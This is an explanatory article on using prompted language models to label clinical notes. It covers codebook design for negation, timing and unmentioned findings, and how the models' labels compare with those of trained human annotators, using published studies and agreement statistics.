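# Labelling clinical text with prompted language models, and how the labels compare with those of trained human annotators

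## What it means to label clinical text

Labelling clinical text means reading the notes that doctors and nurses write about patients and recording, for each item on a fixed list, whether the note supports it. Hospitals and researchers also call this annotation, chart review or abstraction. The list, with its rules for when each item applies, is called the codebook, and a person who has learned to apply it is a trained annotator. Labelling turns the notes into a table of data that researchers can count and analyse. Since about 2022, researchers have also used for this work general-purpose large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, which can take on a new task from written instructions.

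Here is a short invented note from a neurology clinic.

> 58-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis, here for follow-up. Caught her foot on a kerb in March and came down on her left wrist; X-ray clear. No double vision. Uses a cane outdoors. Clumsy on finger-to-nose testing, right side. Mother had a tremor. Continues oxybutynin. High fall risk, precautions discussed.

An annotator with a codebook of six items might record the following.

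| Item | Label | Wording that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Present | "Caught her foot on a kerb … came down on her left wrist" |
| Ataxia (poorly coordinated movement) | Present | "Clumsy on finger-to-nose testing" |
| Gait impairment | Present | "Uses a cane outdoors" |
| Double vision | Absent | "No double vision" |
| Tremor | Absent | "Mother had a tremor" |
| Bladder symptoms | Depends on the codebook | "Continues oxybutynin" |

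The word "fall" appears once, in a remark about risk, and not in the sentence about the actual fall. The word "ataxia" does not appear; *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026) gives clumsiness on this test as an example of a sign that doctors describe without naming. The tremor is mentioned explicitly, but someone other than the patient has it. Oxybutynin treats an overactive bladder, and the codebook's author has to decide whether a prescription alone justifies the label.

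Researchers use such tables to assemble study groups. A typical step is identifying patients who have or lack a condition, as Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) note in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*. Maintaining a registry, a standing database of people with a given disease or injury, requires the same facts year after year. Researchers also use labels to train smaller models. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used large models to mark the phrases in radiology reports that rule out a finding, such as "no evidence of dissection", and then trained compact classifiers on those marks. Classifiers trained on human labels did slightly better.

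### Why billing codes do not suffice

Hospitals already hold one table of this sort. They assign each visit codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a worldwide catalogue of diagnoses. A researcher can search millions of these codes in seconds, though hospitals do not collect them primarily for research. Campbell, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, reviewed 280 studies that checked diagnosis codes against another source, most often the chart. In the middle half of the results, 44% to 91% of patients with a condition had a code for it, and 90% to nearly 100% of patients without the condition had no such code. A missing code is therefore weak evidence that a patient is free of the disease. The review did not cover codes for symptoms and signs, so it does not show how accurately codes record facts like an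 unsteady gait.

Falls show how the gap arises. A fall is seldom a diagnosis itself, so staff tend to code the broken hip and leave out how it broke, and many hospitals do not require the separate codes for external causes. Taseh, Sasanfar and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Natural Language Processing versus International Classification of Diseases Codes*, found that ICD codes picked up 26% of the notes that recorded a fall among hip-fracture patients in four hospitals around Boston. Codes did better in Hong Kong, where Qian, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Rule-Based Natural Language Processing Algorithm*, pooled the fall-related records that human readers found in admission notes with those found through codes. Codes identified about 60% of the pool and human readers identified 88%. The readers missed some records because the admission had a code but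 no informative note, so labels from notes add to the codes without making them redundant.

Mukherjee and colleagues point out that billing codes often lag behind treatment while a patient is still in hospital, so the daily progress notes are the main source for the diagnosis.

### What a label attaches to

Whoever writes a codebook also has to choose the unit of labelling. In the table above, the unit is the whole note, so one mention anywhere in the note is enough to make an item present. The unit can also be a passage, such as a sentence or a few lines around a keyword, or a patient, whose record may run to hundreds of notes.

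Combining note labels into a patient label requires explicit rules. Qian and colleagues labelled 2,153 notes from 2,095 admissions of 1,000 patients and counted a patient as a faller if any of their notes recorded a fall. Under this rule, a single false positive is enough to misclassify a patient, and the chance of one grows with the length of the record. An "any mention" rule also fails for facts that change, such as smoking status. The patients in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) had a median of 269 notes each, and someone recorded as a non-smoker in one note might be recorded as a smoker in a later one. The researchers wrote separate merging rules for each variable.

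Labelling whole notes is a different task from locating and coding each mention, although people often call both "extraction". To code a mention, an annotator or program marks where the relevant phrase starts and ends, matches it to a standard term, and attaches the term's identifier from a vocabulary such as the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs and symptoms. For example, "clumsy on finger-to-nose testing" is matched to "ataxia". In *Inter-rater agreement for the annotation of neurologic signs and symptoms* (2023), an earlier neurology study, three annotators did the first step by hand, highlighting every sign and symptom in each note and tagging each phrase by its length and form. Each step can fail separately. Hier and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models interpreted a clinical concept correctly but failed to retrieve its identifier.

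Matching each drug to its dose requires labelling individual mentions, but identifying which patients fell does not, and a system's score on one task is a poor guide to its score on the other. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022) compares GPT-3, an early general-purpose model from OpenAI, with a classifier trained on 4,800 labelled summaries of clinical trials. The classifier was better at marking the exact words that described the treatments being compared. But GPT-3 correctly identified the treatments in 17 of 20 summaries, while the classifier did so in only 7, even with some generous assumptions in its favour. Many of GPT-3's errors in the marking task were matters of convention, such as including a dosing schedule that the guidelines left out.

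The same caution applies when tools built for coding mentions are tested on whole notes. Hier and colleagues ran three such tools on their whole-note task, and all three did worse than the language models. The tools handled findings with distinctive names, such as tremor, better than gait impairment, which a doctor may convey by mentioning a cane or poor balance. Hier and colleagues do not call this a failure of the tools, because the tools were not designed for that task.

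### Earlier methods and their costs

The oldest way to label clinical text is to pay people to read it. Annotators study the codebook, practise on sample notes, label independently and then settle their differences. How often they agree is the benchmark for any program that might replace them. The work is slow and needs medical knowledge and long concentration. According to *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (2026), registrars in American hospitals each process hundreds of cancer cases a year, spending multiple hours on each, and researchers can wait up to three years for the combined data. For *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (2025), five breast surgeons spent about 1,025 hours over seven months on 1,336 cases, or about 46 minutes each. Simpler questions take less time. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification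 Strategy* (2026), on a disease of the oesophagus, reports that a trained clinician needs 15 to 20 minutes to review a record.

Text search is a quicker alternative, but a single keyword matches too much. In the invented note, a search for "fall" also returns "fall precaution" and "falling asleep". Programmers therefore add hand-written rules. Qian and colleagues searched each note for any expression of falling, then for phrases that confirm a fall ("slipped and fell") and phrases that rule one out. A note counted as fall-related if it contained a fall expression and either had a confirming phrase or had no phrase ruling a fall out. They reread the errors, extended the phrase lists and repeated the cycle until the rules met their targets. On patients held back for testing, the rules found 28 of 30 fall notes and raised 4 false alarms. Anyone can inspect such rules, and they run on an ordinary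 hospital computer without sending data anywhere. However, two people still had to read all 2,153 notes to tune and test the rules, which answer one question in one hospital system's style of English. Results elsewhere vary widely. An earlier set of rules for Japanese notes, which Qian and colleagues cite, caught every fall, but only about 6% of the notes it flagged described one.

To build a trained classifier, people label a large set of notes, and a program works out statistically which words and phrases go with which label, so nobody has to write rules. Taseh and colleagues trained classifiers to find notes that record falls, using expert-labelled notes from a set of 1,769, and the best one recognised 98% of the notes with falls. The same approach managed only 65% on how the patient fell, with 783 notes to work from. Labelling the notes takes the most work, and a new question needs a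 newly labelled set. *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning* (2020), a systematic review, lists projects that hand-labelled 8,288 radiology reports for falls, 3,467 psychotherapy notes and 2,000 colonoscopy notes. Weng and colleagues estimate that labelling 4,200 radiology reports takes 63 to 126 hours of expert time. Small sets may not be enough. Hier and colleagues could give a modern medical classifier only 80 notes at a time to learn 17 categories, some of them rare, and it did poorly.

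### Prompting a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model needs neither phrase lists nor a training set of labelled notes. The researcher writes a prompt, which is the instructions and text given to the model, and can include the codebook unchanged. Hier and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, 100 complete notes, one at a time, each preceded by the same definitions of 17 neurological categories that their human annotators had used. For each note, the model marked every category as present or absent and returned an excerpt as evidence. To change the question, a researcher edits a paragraph of instructions, whereas a trained classifier would need newly labelled notes.

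This was zero-shot prompting, because the prompt contained definitions but no worked examples. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of sample notes with their correct labels, and one-shot prompting adds only one. The examples become part of the prompt and don't change the model itself. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, compared twelve studies of labelling across many fields and found that adding examples did not consistently improve the labels. Some researchers got better labels with examples, and at least one team got worse ones.

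In the oesophagus study, building and refining the system took 60 to 80 hours. GPT-4 then took 10 to 12 seconds per patient record, at a cost of $0.50 to $0.80. Prices have since dropped. Weng and colleagues paid about $0.018 per radiology report for GPT-5.3 Chat in 2026, though the tasks differ in length. Projects still have to budget for human reading, because measuring how good the model's labels are requires some human labels.

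### Two early steps, 2022 and 2023

Before 2022, teams that tried GPT-3 on biomedical text could not match specialised systems. Agrawal and colleagues had more success with GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. They tested five tasks, including expanding ambiguous abbreviations ("PT" can mean patient, physical therapy or a clotting test) and listing each drug with its status as active, discontinued or neither. Data agreements barred them from sending most existing collections of notes to OpenAI, so two of the team labelled new sets of 105 snippets from a public source. For each task, they used five examples to help them write a prompt, then wrote a short program, called a resolver, to turn the model's free text into a table. On most tasks, the system matched or beat the alternatives, including some with task-specific training.

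They also found that an example in the prompt mostly showed the model what form to reply in. When the task was to find what a pronoun referred to, one worked example made the answers more precise and much easier to process, and an example with a wrong answer worked equally well. Examples also showed the model which labels existed, so if no drug in the example had the status "neither", the model seldom used that status.

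Two of the weaknesses they reported matter for labelling by codebook. Clinical guidelines often run to several pages, and the model did not reliably follow fine distinctions. It also tended to give an answer when there was none. When asked to list discontinued drugs in a note that had only active ones, it usually listed an active drug. These findings date from 2022, and several generations of models have been released since.

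A year later, Goel, Gueta and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction*, gave the model a smaller role. Google's PaLM 2 drafted labels for the drugs in hospital discharge summaries and for each drug's dose, route, frequency and duration, and experts corrected the drafts. The task was mention-level, and the 216 test summaries contained 7,603 drug names. Goel and colleagues tuned the system to mark too much rather than too little, because a person can delete a wrong label faster than add a missing one.

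When one person labelled a summary from scratch and an expert then corrected it, the two spent a combined 26.7 minutes on average. An expert correcting the model's draft took 11.3 minutes, 58% less, and the final labels were about equally good. That saving depends on comparing the model's draft with the work of two people. Where an expert did the first pass, the labels were already about as good without a second reader, and the model's draft cut the time from 16.2 to 12.0 minutes, or 26%.

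Annotators still correct draft labels, now on harder material. Neuse and colleagues had four clinicians fill in a bowel-disease research database, partly by hand and partly by correcting a model's entries, each linked to its source note. With the model's entries to correct, the median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6, and the share of correct entries rose from 68% to 89%, with the largest gains on facts scattered across several notes. Hier and colleagues scored GPT-5.2's labels with no human correction and found them close to the human annotators' labels.

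## Defining the categories

A codebook's author has to write down many decisions, such as whether "continues oxybutynin" counts as a bladder symptom, because rereading the note will not settle them.

In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a codebook template that also works for medicine, though they used it to classify what maths tutors say to pupils. Each category has five fields: an explanation, clear examples, similar cases that do not qualify, borderline cases that do, and clear non-examples. In the first draft, the two experts explained every category but left many of the other fields sparse. They filled these in over six months as they came across awkward cases.

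He and colleagues also had a model put six types of question to the experts about a category. For "gait impairment" in a neurology codebook, the questions and some possible answers would be:

| Question | Possible answer for gait impairment |
|---|---|
| What is the core of the category, whatever the wording? | The patient walks abnormally or needs help to walk |
| What must the note contain? | A statement about walking, not only about leg strength |
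| What looks similar but stays out? | A wheelchair used for a week after ankle surgery |
| Where is the border with a neighbouring category? | A fall goes under "fall", unless the note also describes the walking |
| Does a passing mention count? | Yes, "uses a cane outdoors" is enough |
| What about odd cases? | A patient too ill to leave bed: no label either way |

Clinical notes raise further questions, because doctors often write about problems that the patient does not have, used to have or might develop.

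### Negation, time and whose problem it is

Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007) reduced much of this to three properties in *ConText*. Their program, also called ConText, read emergency department reports for signs of acute respiratory illness. It assigned a value for each property to every mention of a condition such as cough or fever.

| Property | Default value | Other values | Example of a change from the default |
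|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Affirmed | Negated | "No fever" |
| Temporality | Recent | Historical, hypothetical | "Patient should return if she develops fever" |
| Experiencer | Patient | Other | "The patient's father has a history of CHF" (heart failure) |

The program keeps the default unless the condition falls within the scope of a trigger phrase. "Denies" triggers negation, and its scope runs to the end of the sentence unless a word such as "but" ends it sooner. In "She denies headache but complains of dizziness", the program therefore marks headache as negated but not dizziness. A list of false triggers prevents it from treating "no increase" as a negation. Some triggers come after the condition, as in "viral infection is ruled out", an example from *ContextD*, a version of the method for Dutch notes.

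Human annotators need defaults as much as programs do. For example, the codebook should specify that "cough" with no qualifier means the patient has a cough now.

Chapman and colleagues had a physician label 90 reports, which contained 1,620 mentions of the conditions. The physician marked 773 mentions as negated, 95 as historical, 40 as hypothetical and 8 as referring to someone other than the patient. Anyone who ignored negation would have misread nearly half the mentions. Relatives' conditions would probably come up more often in a clinic that takes detailed family histories.

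Judging when a condition occurred was harder than judging whether it was negated. Chapman and colleagues called a condition historical if it began at least 14 days before the visit, which is a sensible cutoff for spotting acute illness, but the program found only about two-thirds of the historical conditions. One reason is that "history" can cover decades in "history of COPD", a chronic lung disease, and a few days in "no history of nasal congestion". When the physician, who had 30 years of experience, rechecked his labels against the program's output, he changed 35 of his decisions about time and only 4 about negation. A 14-day cutoff would make little sense for multiple sclerosis, where symptoms come and go over months, but a codebook for it still needs to state a period, such as "at this visit", "since the last visit" or "ever".

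### Suspected and conditional findings

ConText has no value for a diagnosis that the doctor only suspects. A 2010 competition, run by the American research programme i2b2 with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), included a label for such diagnoses. Competitors had to assign one of six labels to each medical problem already marked in hospital notes. *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Riloff and Meystre, 2011) reports how often each label occurred among the 18,550 test mentions and the winning program's F1 score for each label. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

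| Label | Share of mentions | Best program's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 70.2% | 96 |
| Absent | 19.5% | 94 |
| Possible | 4.8% | 64 |
| Hypothetical | 3.9% | 88 |
| Conditional | 0.9% | 26 |
| Not associated with the patient | 0.8% | 82 |

Rare labels give a program less to learn from, but rarity doesn't fully explain the low score for "conditional". It scored 26, while "not associated with the patient", which was about equally rare, scored 82. A relative's illness usually comes with a word like "mother". "Conditional" was meant for problems that appear only in certain circumstances, such as breathlessness on climbing stairs, but the guidelines also put allergies there. A reader who had not studied the guidelines would be unlikely to guess that. Kim and colleagues' program labelled most conditional problems as present, and they later improved it partly by having it check for section headings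 about allergies.

"Possible" is hard to define for a different reason. Doctors express varying degrees of doubt with phrases such as "probable MS", "cannot exclude MS" and "MS?", and two careful readers may disagree about which count as confirmed and which as suspected. A codebook can list the phrases that belong in each category. It should also state how to handle suspected cases when the final table has no column for them. A study recruiting patients for a drug trial would leave them out, while a safety study looking for every potential side effect might count them.

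The 2010 i2b2/VA labels don't include one for past problems. Neither scheme is complete, so a codebook author can reasonably take the time rule from ConText and the label for suspected problems from the i2b2/VA task.

### Absent, or not mentioned

A doctor who writes "no tremor" has looked for a tremor, or at least asked about one. When a note does not mention tremor, the doctor may have looked and found nothing worth recording, or may never have looked. A codebook with only two values, present and absent, puts both notes under "absent".

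Suppose that out of 100 patients' notes, 20 record a tremor, 30 rule it out and 50 do not mention it. A label with only two values combines the last two groups, so the researcher reports tremor in 20% of patients and cannot see that half the notes do not mention it. Among patients whose notes mention tremor, the figure is 40%. The true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how many of the other 50 patients have a tremor. It is probably near the low end for a sign that any neurologist would notice and write down, but there is much less reason to think so for something patients seldom volunteer, such as sexual difficulties.

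Older clinical schemes often kept the distinction. In a 2008 i2b2 competition on obesity and 15 related diseases, experts labelled each disease in a discharge summary as present, absent, questionable or unmentioned. *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes* reports that "present" meant the patient has or had the disease, and "unmentioned" meant the summary had no information about it. Summaries rarely ruled out a disease explicitly. According to *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks*, none of the training summaries did so for depression, so a researcher looking for patients without depression would have had to rely on summaries that didn't mention it.

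Label values can also be tailored to the subject. *Heart disease risk factors detection from electronic health records* describes a 2006 task on smoking in which the labels were past smoker, current smoker, smoker, non-smoker and unknown. "Smoker" covers notes that do not make clear whether the patient has quit. *Keyword-optimized template insertion for clinical note classification via prompt-based learning* uses three values for painful periods: yes, no and unknown. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026), the labels for the type of multiple sclerosis include both "not documented" and "unknown". A codebook with both needs a rule to separate them, such as reserving "unknown" for notes in which the doctor discusses the type but cannot determine it.

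Two values are enough when only positive findings matter, as when a researcher wants to find patients who fell and will read their charts anyway. Three are needed when "absent" will be used as evidence, whether to form a comparison group without the condition, estimate how common a finding is, or track whether a symptom has gone away. Three values also matter when some clinics write much fuller notes than others, because with only two, patients appear healthier at clinics where doctors write less.

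Software can also blur the distinction between a negative finding and a lack of evidence. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, built a labelling tool with seven cancer research teams. The tool split long notes into chunks and passed each one to a model, which returned negative findings for chunks that had nothing to do with the question. For one task, on whether patients had further treatment after surgery, the fix was to instruct the model to return nothing when a chunk held no evidence.

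### Drugs, test results and inferred diagnoses

For the 2008 obesity competition, experts labelled the summaries in two ways. In the "textual" version, they accepted only explicit evidence of a disease. In the "intuitive" version, they used medical judgement to decide whether the patient had it, and the organisers dropped the "unmentioned" label, so the experts had to choose another label even when a summary did not mention the disease. Both approaches are legitimate, but annotators using different approaches will often disagree without either making a mistake.

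Much of the difficulty in inferring a condition comes from drugs. Metformin suggests diabetes, but doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome. Test results vary in how strongly they support a diagnosis. Chapman and colleagues' system turned "pulse rate 75" into "no tachycardia", which is safe because tachycardia means a fast heartbeat and the pulse rate is enough to rule it out. One high blood sugar reading does not establish diabetes in the same way. A codebook that permits such inferences should therefore list the drugs and cut-off values that count, instead of leaving each reader to decide from their own training.

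It is often better to make the drug a separate item. If annotators record "takes metformin" and "diabetes stated" in different columns, the researcher can decide later whether to combine them and can check how much the answer depends on that choice. If annotators use one label for both, separating them later means rereading the notes.

### One entry in full: spasticity

Spasticity is a stiffness of the muscles that increases when someone moves the limb faster. It follows damage to the brain or spinal cord and is common in multiple sclerosis. A first draft of the entry might read:

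> **Spasticity.** Mark present if the patient has spasticity.

Nobody would object to this definition, and it settles almost nothing. Here are three invented notes on which sensible readers could split:

- **Note A:** "MS, stable. Baclofen prescribed." Baclofen is a muscle relaxant, and its main use is to treat spasticity. One reader marks spasticity as present. Another points out that doctors sometimes prescribe baclofen for persistent hiccups or alcohol dependence, and that this doctor has not given a reason.
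- **Note B:** "Spastic paraparesis, walks with two sticks." Paraparesis is weakness of both legs. One reader sees "spastic" and marks the category. Another files the whole phrase under "weakness" and moves on.
- **Note C:** "Legs loose on examination, no spasticity today. Continue baclofen." One reader marks it absent. Another reads "today" as a hint that the patient has it on other days, and takes the continued drug as confirmation.

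The study's question has to come before the rule. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether doctors recorded spasticity as a current problem at each visit. The entry could then become:

The spasticity category covers spasticity as recorded at this visit. The label is **present** if the writer states that the patient has spasticity now. The word "spastic" inside a diagnosis or description counts ("spastic paraparesis", "spastic gait"), and other categories may apply to the same phrase. An Ashworth score (a 0-to-4 rating of muscle stiffness) above 0 also counts, as does "spasticity, well controlled on baclofen", because the writer still lists it as a problem. The label is **absent** if the writer states that the patient has no spasticity at this visit, even if earlier notes record it or treatment continues. The label is **not mentioned** in all other cases. Cramps, brisk reflexes, a relative's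 spasticity or a drug alone do not count as present, but "baclofen for spasticity" does. A note that says "possible spasticity" is labelled not mentioned and flagged for review.

Under this entry, Note A is "not mentioned", Note B is "present" and Note C is "absent". A two-value version would have given Notes A and C the same label, although the doctor who wrote Note C examined the legs and the doctor who wrote Note A apparently did not.

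A different study would need different rules. If the question were whether a patient had ever had spasticity, Note C would not be enough for a "no", and the researcher would have to look through earlier notes. If the question were how many patients need treatment for spasticity, Note A might matter most, and a separate item for baclofen would be worth adding. The rule about "well controlled" is also open to argument, but every annotator, human or model, should apply the same one.

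### Rules that clinicians do not write down

People leave some rules out of the codebook because they no longer notice that they follow them. Sivaraman and colleagues recorded 28 sessions over eight months with nine researchers from the cancer teams, who were trying to turn their chart-review habits into instructions for a model, mostly GPT-5 mini. Many of the researchers had labelled such charts by hand. They ran into obstacles in 12 of 14 tasks.

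Many of the missing rules were about which notes to trust. One researcher took the date of diagnosis from tissue samples or surgery and never from the clinician's note, which "is not always accurate". Another, who was looking for cancer stage in pathology reports, trusted the diagnostics section over the clinical history when the two conflicted. The researcher could not simply tell the model to do the same, because not every report had those sections. Doctors also copy text from earlier notes into new ones, including any errors, so the latest note is often the most complete but not always correct.

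Others were rules of inference. Performance status, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life, is often not written down. One researcher described teaching students to infer it from the latest notes by checking whether the patient uses a walking aid or lives in a nursing home. Experienced reviewers routinely make this kind of inference, which is the same kind as inferring spasticity from baclofen.

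Dates were again a problem, because notes often gave them vaguely, as in "six months ago", which is little use for a rule about recurrence within three years. Evidence of recurrence could appear in a biopsy, a scan or a doctor's remark, and a reviewer had to compare these to separate suspicion from confirmation and find the earliest date. The researchers also had to specify whether they meant a cancer returning at its original site or appearing elsewhere. Cancer stage proved one of the hardest items to extract, because different specialists record different versions of it and it changes as the disease spreads. One researcher had expected it to be easy, explaining, "I know where to look." Reasons for missing a colonoscopy sound harder to extract, but they needed almost no revision because the model could answer in free text.

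Gaps in the rules caused only some of the obstacles. The tool also read each chunk separately, so it could not combine evidence across notes, and somebody had to clean up duplicate answers. The unwritten rules would have troubled a new human annotator just as much, though that person could have asked a colleague. A practical way to find such rules is to have an experienced reviewer label a few charts while explaining each choice aloud, and to write down whatever the codebook does not contain.

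### How much a clearer codebook helps

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared human and model labelling of political texts. They took yes-or-no categories from 14 published studies, wrote a codebook for each, and labelled 100 texts per category themselves. They did not train together or discuss difficult cases, so that their only guidance would be the codebook. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, labelled the same texts with the same instructions.

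The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement among the three people ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to about zero for "emotive rhetoric". The models also tended to agree with people more on the categories where people agreed more with each other. On the seven categories with higher human agreement, the human average was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the humans. On the other seven, the human average was 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Models were also much more likely to match one person's label when the other two people agreed on the text. Much of the apparent model error therefore involves texts or rules that people also disagree about. However, the human benchmark is low, because annotators who train together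 usually agree more than these three did.

Nakamura and colleagues used texts from American officials' deliberations during Cold War crises. They revised the codebook for one category, which recorded whether a text dealt mainly with an adversary's politics or with military matters, and had the annotators and models label the texts again. Agreement among the three human annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed better with them, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small models from 2024, did worse with the longer codebook. This result matters for hospitals that run a small model on their own computers to keep notes private, since a codebook that helps their staff may worsen their model's labels.

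It is hard to attribute the jump to clearer definitions alone. Nakamura and colleagues say the revision added clearer definitions and more explicit rules, but these are nearly identical in the two versions they print. The main addition is four sample texts, two political and two military. The same three people also labelled the same 100 texts both times, and one of them had written the revision. Practice cannot explain all of the improvement, because most of the recent models improved too, and they retained nothing from the first round. The result also covers only one category, and a vague one. A similar revision might help a lot with "gait impairment" but little with "double vision", which leaves less to interpretation.

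A poor codebook can still produce high agreement. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing every unclear text into "no" can raise agreement while making the labels less faithful to the concept. For example, annotators told to mark spasticity only when that exact word appears would agree almost perfectly, but they would miss every note that mentions only a "spastic gait".

### Using disagreement between models to find hard cases

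Experts cannot rule on every difficult case in thousands of notes, but disagreement between models can help select which cases they see. Nakamura and colleagues asked five subject specialists to label texts on two of their topics. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, and 60% on those where the models disagreed most.

He and colleagues built a procedure on the same idea, using the first draft of their tutoring codebook, which had 29 categories plus "none". Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 remarks by tutors. He and colleagues scored the disagreement on each remark as

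D = −Σ p log₂ p ÷ log₂ n

where p is the share of models choosing a given label, the sum runs over the labels chosen, and n is the number of models. If all six models agree, D is 0, and if all six choose different labels, it is 1. An even split between two labels gives about 0.39. From the contested remarks, the researchers picked 120 that covered many different confusions between categories. Two experts labelled 60 each and explained their reasons, without seeing the models' answers. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then used the explanations to rewrite 24 entries in the codebook.

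To compare codebooks, the six original models applied each one to 4,032 other remarks that the experts had already labelled.

| Codebook | Accuracy of the models' labels |
|---|---|
| First draft | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a model with no expert input | 53.1% |
| Model's rewrite, checked and edited by experts | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |
| Rewritten from experts' answers to questions (best version) | 60.5% |
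| Rewritten from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |

The models could find the ambiguities but could not resolve them without expert input. The rewriting model had to guess which side of each boundary the experts would choose, and its rewrite was no more accurate than the first draft. Having experts edit those guesses helped little, but it helped most to have them decide actual cases and explain their decisions, which took each expert just under three hours.

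Those three hours followed six months' work on the same material, so a team starting from scratch is unlikely to gain as much from three hours. The experts also did the three exercises in a fixed order, with labelling last, when they had the most practice. The evidence comes from one project on maths tutoring, with two experts. Expert rulings on hard cases helped more than expert editing of a model's draft, and that finding seems likely to carry over to clinical codebooks, but the size of the gain may not.

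The method can also miss a mistake that every model makes. If all six models treated baclofen as proof of spasticity, D would be 0 and no expert would see the note. Labelling a small random sample by hand can catch such mistakes, and Nakamura and colleagues advise researchers to do this before they turn to the cases on which models disagree.

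## Making human reference labels and measuring agreement

Before researchers can score a model, people have to label a sample of notes using the codebook. These reference labels contain errors too, and how a team makes them affects every later comparison.

### From practice notes to a frozen reference

Annotators first label a few practice notes, and often go back to the codebook as a result. They then label the study notes without seeing each other's answers. Someone calculates how often they agreed before the team adjudicates, settling each disagreement so that every item has one label. Finally, the team freezes the reference so that nobody changes a label after seeing the model's answer.

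Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used much the same process in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, a study of how language-technology researchers report on their annotators. They revised their categories during pilot rounds and group discussions. At least two people then independently labelled each of 41 papers, filling in 26 fields for each annotation task described. They discussed their disagreements, and a third person ruled on any that remained. The 72 tasks cost about €6,300 in staff time. Discussion costs little, but the more senior or more stubborn person may win, so a third person is safer when the annotators differ in rank.

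They then had a model extract the same fields from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Only 18.7% of the 2,667 annotation tasks had any information on annotator training, and 34.1% had published guidelines. Some teams surely trained people without mentioning it, but when a paper doesn't describe training, a reader who sees low agreement cannot tell whether the texts were hard or the annotators unprepared.

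Freezing the reference labels prevents a bias in the program's favour that even well-meaning reviewers can easily introduce. The physician who labelled reports for the ConText program changed dozens of his labels after seeing its output. Many of those changes were probably right, but a reviewer who rereads only the disputed items will fix the human errors that count against the program and miss the errors that the program also made. In the multiple sclerosis study, Hier and colleagues also reviewed the model's apparent mistakes, but they did not change the reference or the main scores. The team should also keep each annotator's original labels, because a fair comparison with a model depends on them.

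### What a single reader loses

Many projects can afford only one reader per note. In *A reliability study for evaluating information extraction from radiology reports*, Hripcsak, Kuperman and colleagues (1999) had 24 physicians judge from chest X-ray reports whether certain conditions were present. The reliability of a single physician averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.67 to 0.97 across nine conditions, on a scale where 1 means that the labels depend only on the report and not on who reads it.

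The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much combining readers improves reliability. If one reader has reliability r, then k readers together have reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). Two readers would raise a reliability of 0.80 to 0.89, and three would raise it to 0.92. Extra readers help most with the categories that people find hardest. For the least reliable condition, two readers would raise reliability from 0.67 to 0.80.

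With only one reader, the team also cannot measure agreement, so it may not notice that a category is vague. A team that cannot pay two readers to label the whole sample can have a second person label part of it.

### When an annotator settles their own disputes

*Reference standards, judges, and comparison subjects* (Hripcsak and Wilcox, 2002) distinguishes the roles that experts can play in testing a medical system. Experts can do the system's task themselves so that their combined answers form the reference. They can also serve as comparison subjects, whose performance shows what to expect of a person, but having the same expert do both causes problems.

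In the multiple sclerosis study, a pre-medical student and a senior neurologist trained together and then made 1,700 labels each, one for each category in each note. They agreed on 1,535. The neurologist then adjudicated the other 165, choosing their own label 93 times and the student's 72 times. Hier and colleagues acknowledge that adjudication by an independent committee would have been better.

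The 72 reversals show that the neurologist was willing to reconsider, but the ranking of the two annotators still depends on a few of the neurologist's decisions. The neurologist matched the finished reference on 95.8% of labels and the student on 94.5%. If the neurologist had sided with the student in 11 of the 93 cases where they upheld their own label, the student would have had the higher score. A neurologist may well be right more often than a student, but this reference cannot be used to test this, because the neurologist decided which labels counted as correct.

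An adjudicator who has not labelled the notes, and does not know who assigned which label, removes that problem. Even then, adjudication covers only disputed items, so a finding that both annotators overlooked stays "absent" in the reference.

### The measures and what they answer

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | p_o = matching labels ÷ all labels | How often did two labellers give the same label? |
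| Cohen's κ | (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e) | How far did two labellers get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement? |
| Fleiss' κ | Same form, with p_o averaged over pairs of labellers | The same, for three or more labellers |
| Krippendorff's α | 1 − D_o ÷ D_e | The same, when some labels are missing or the categories have an order |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | When a labeller marks a finding, how often does the reference have it? |
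| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | What share of the findings in the reference did the labeller mark? |
| F1 | 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) | How well did the labeller do on precision and recall together? |

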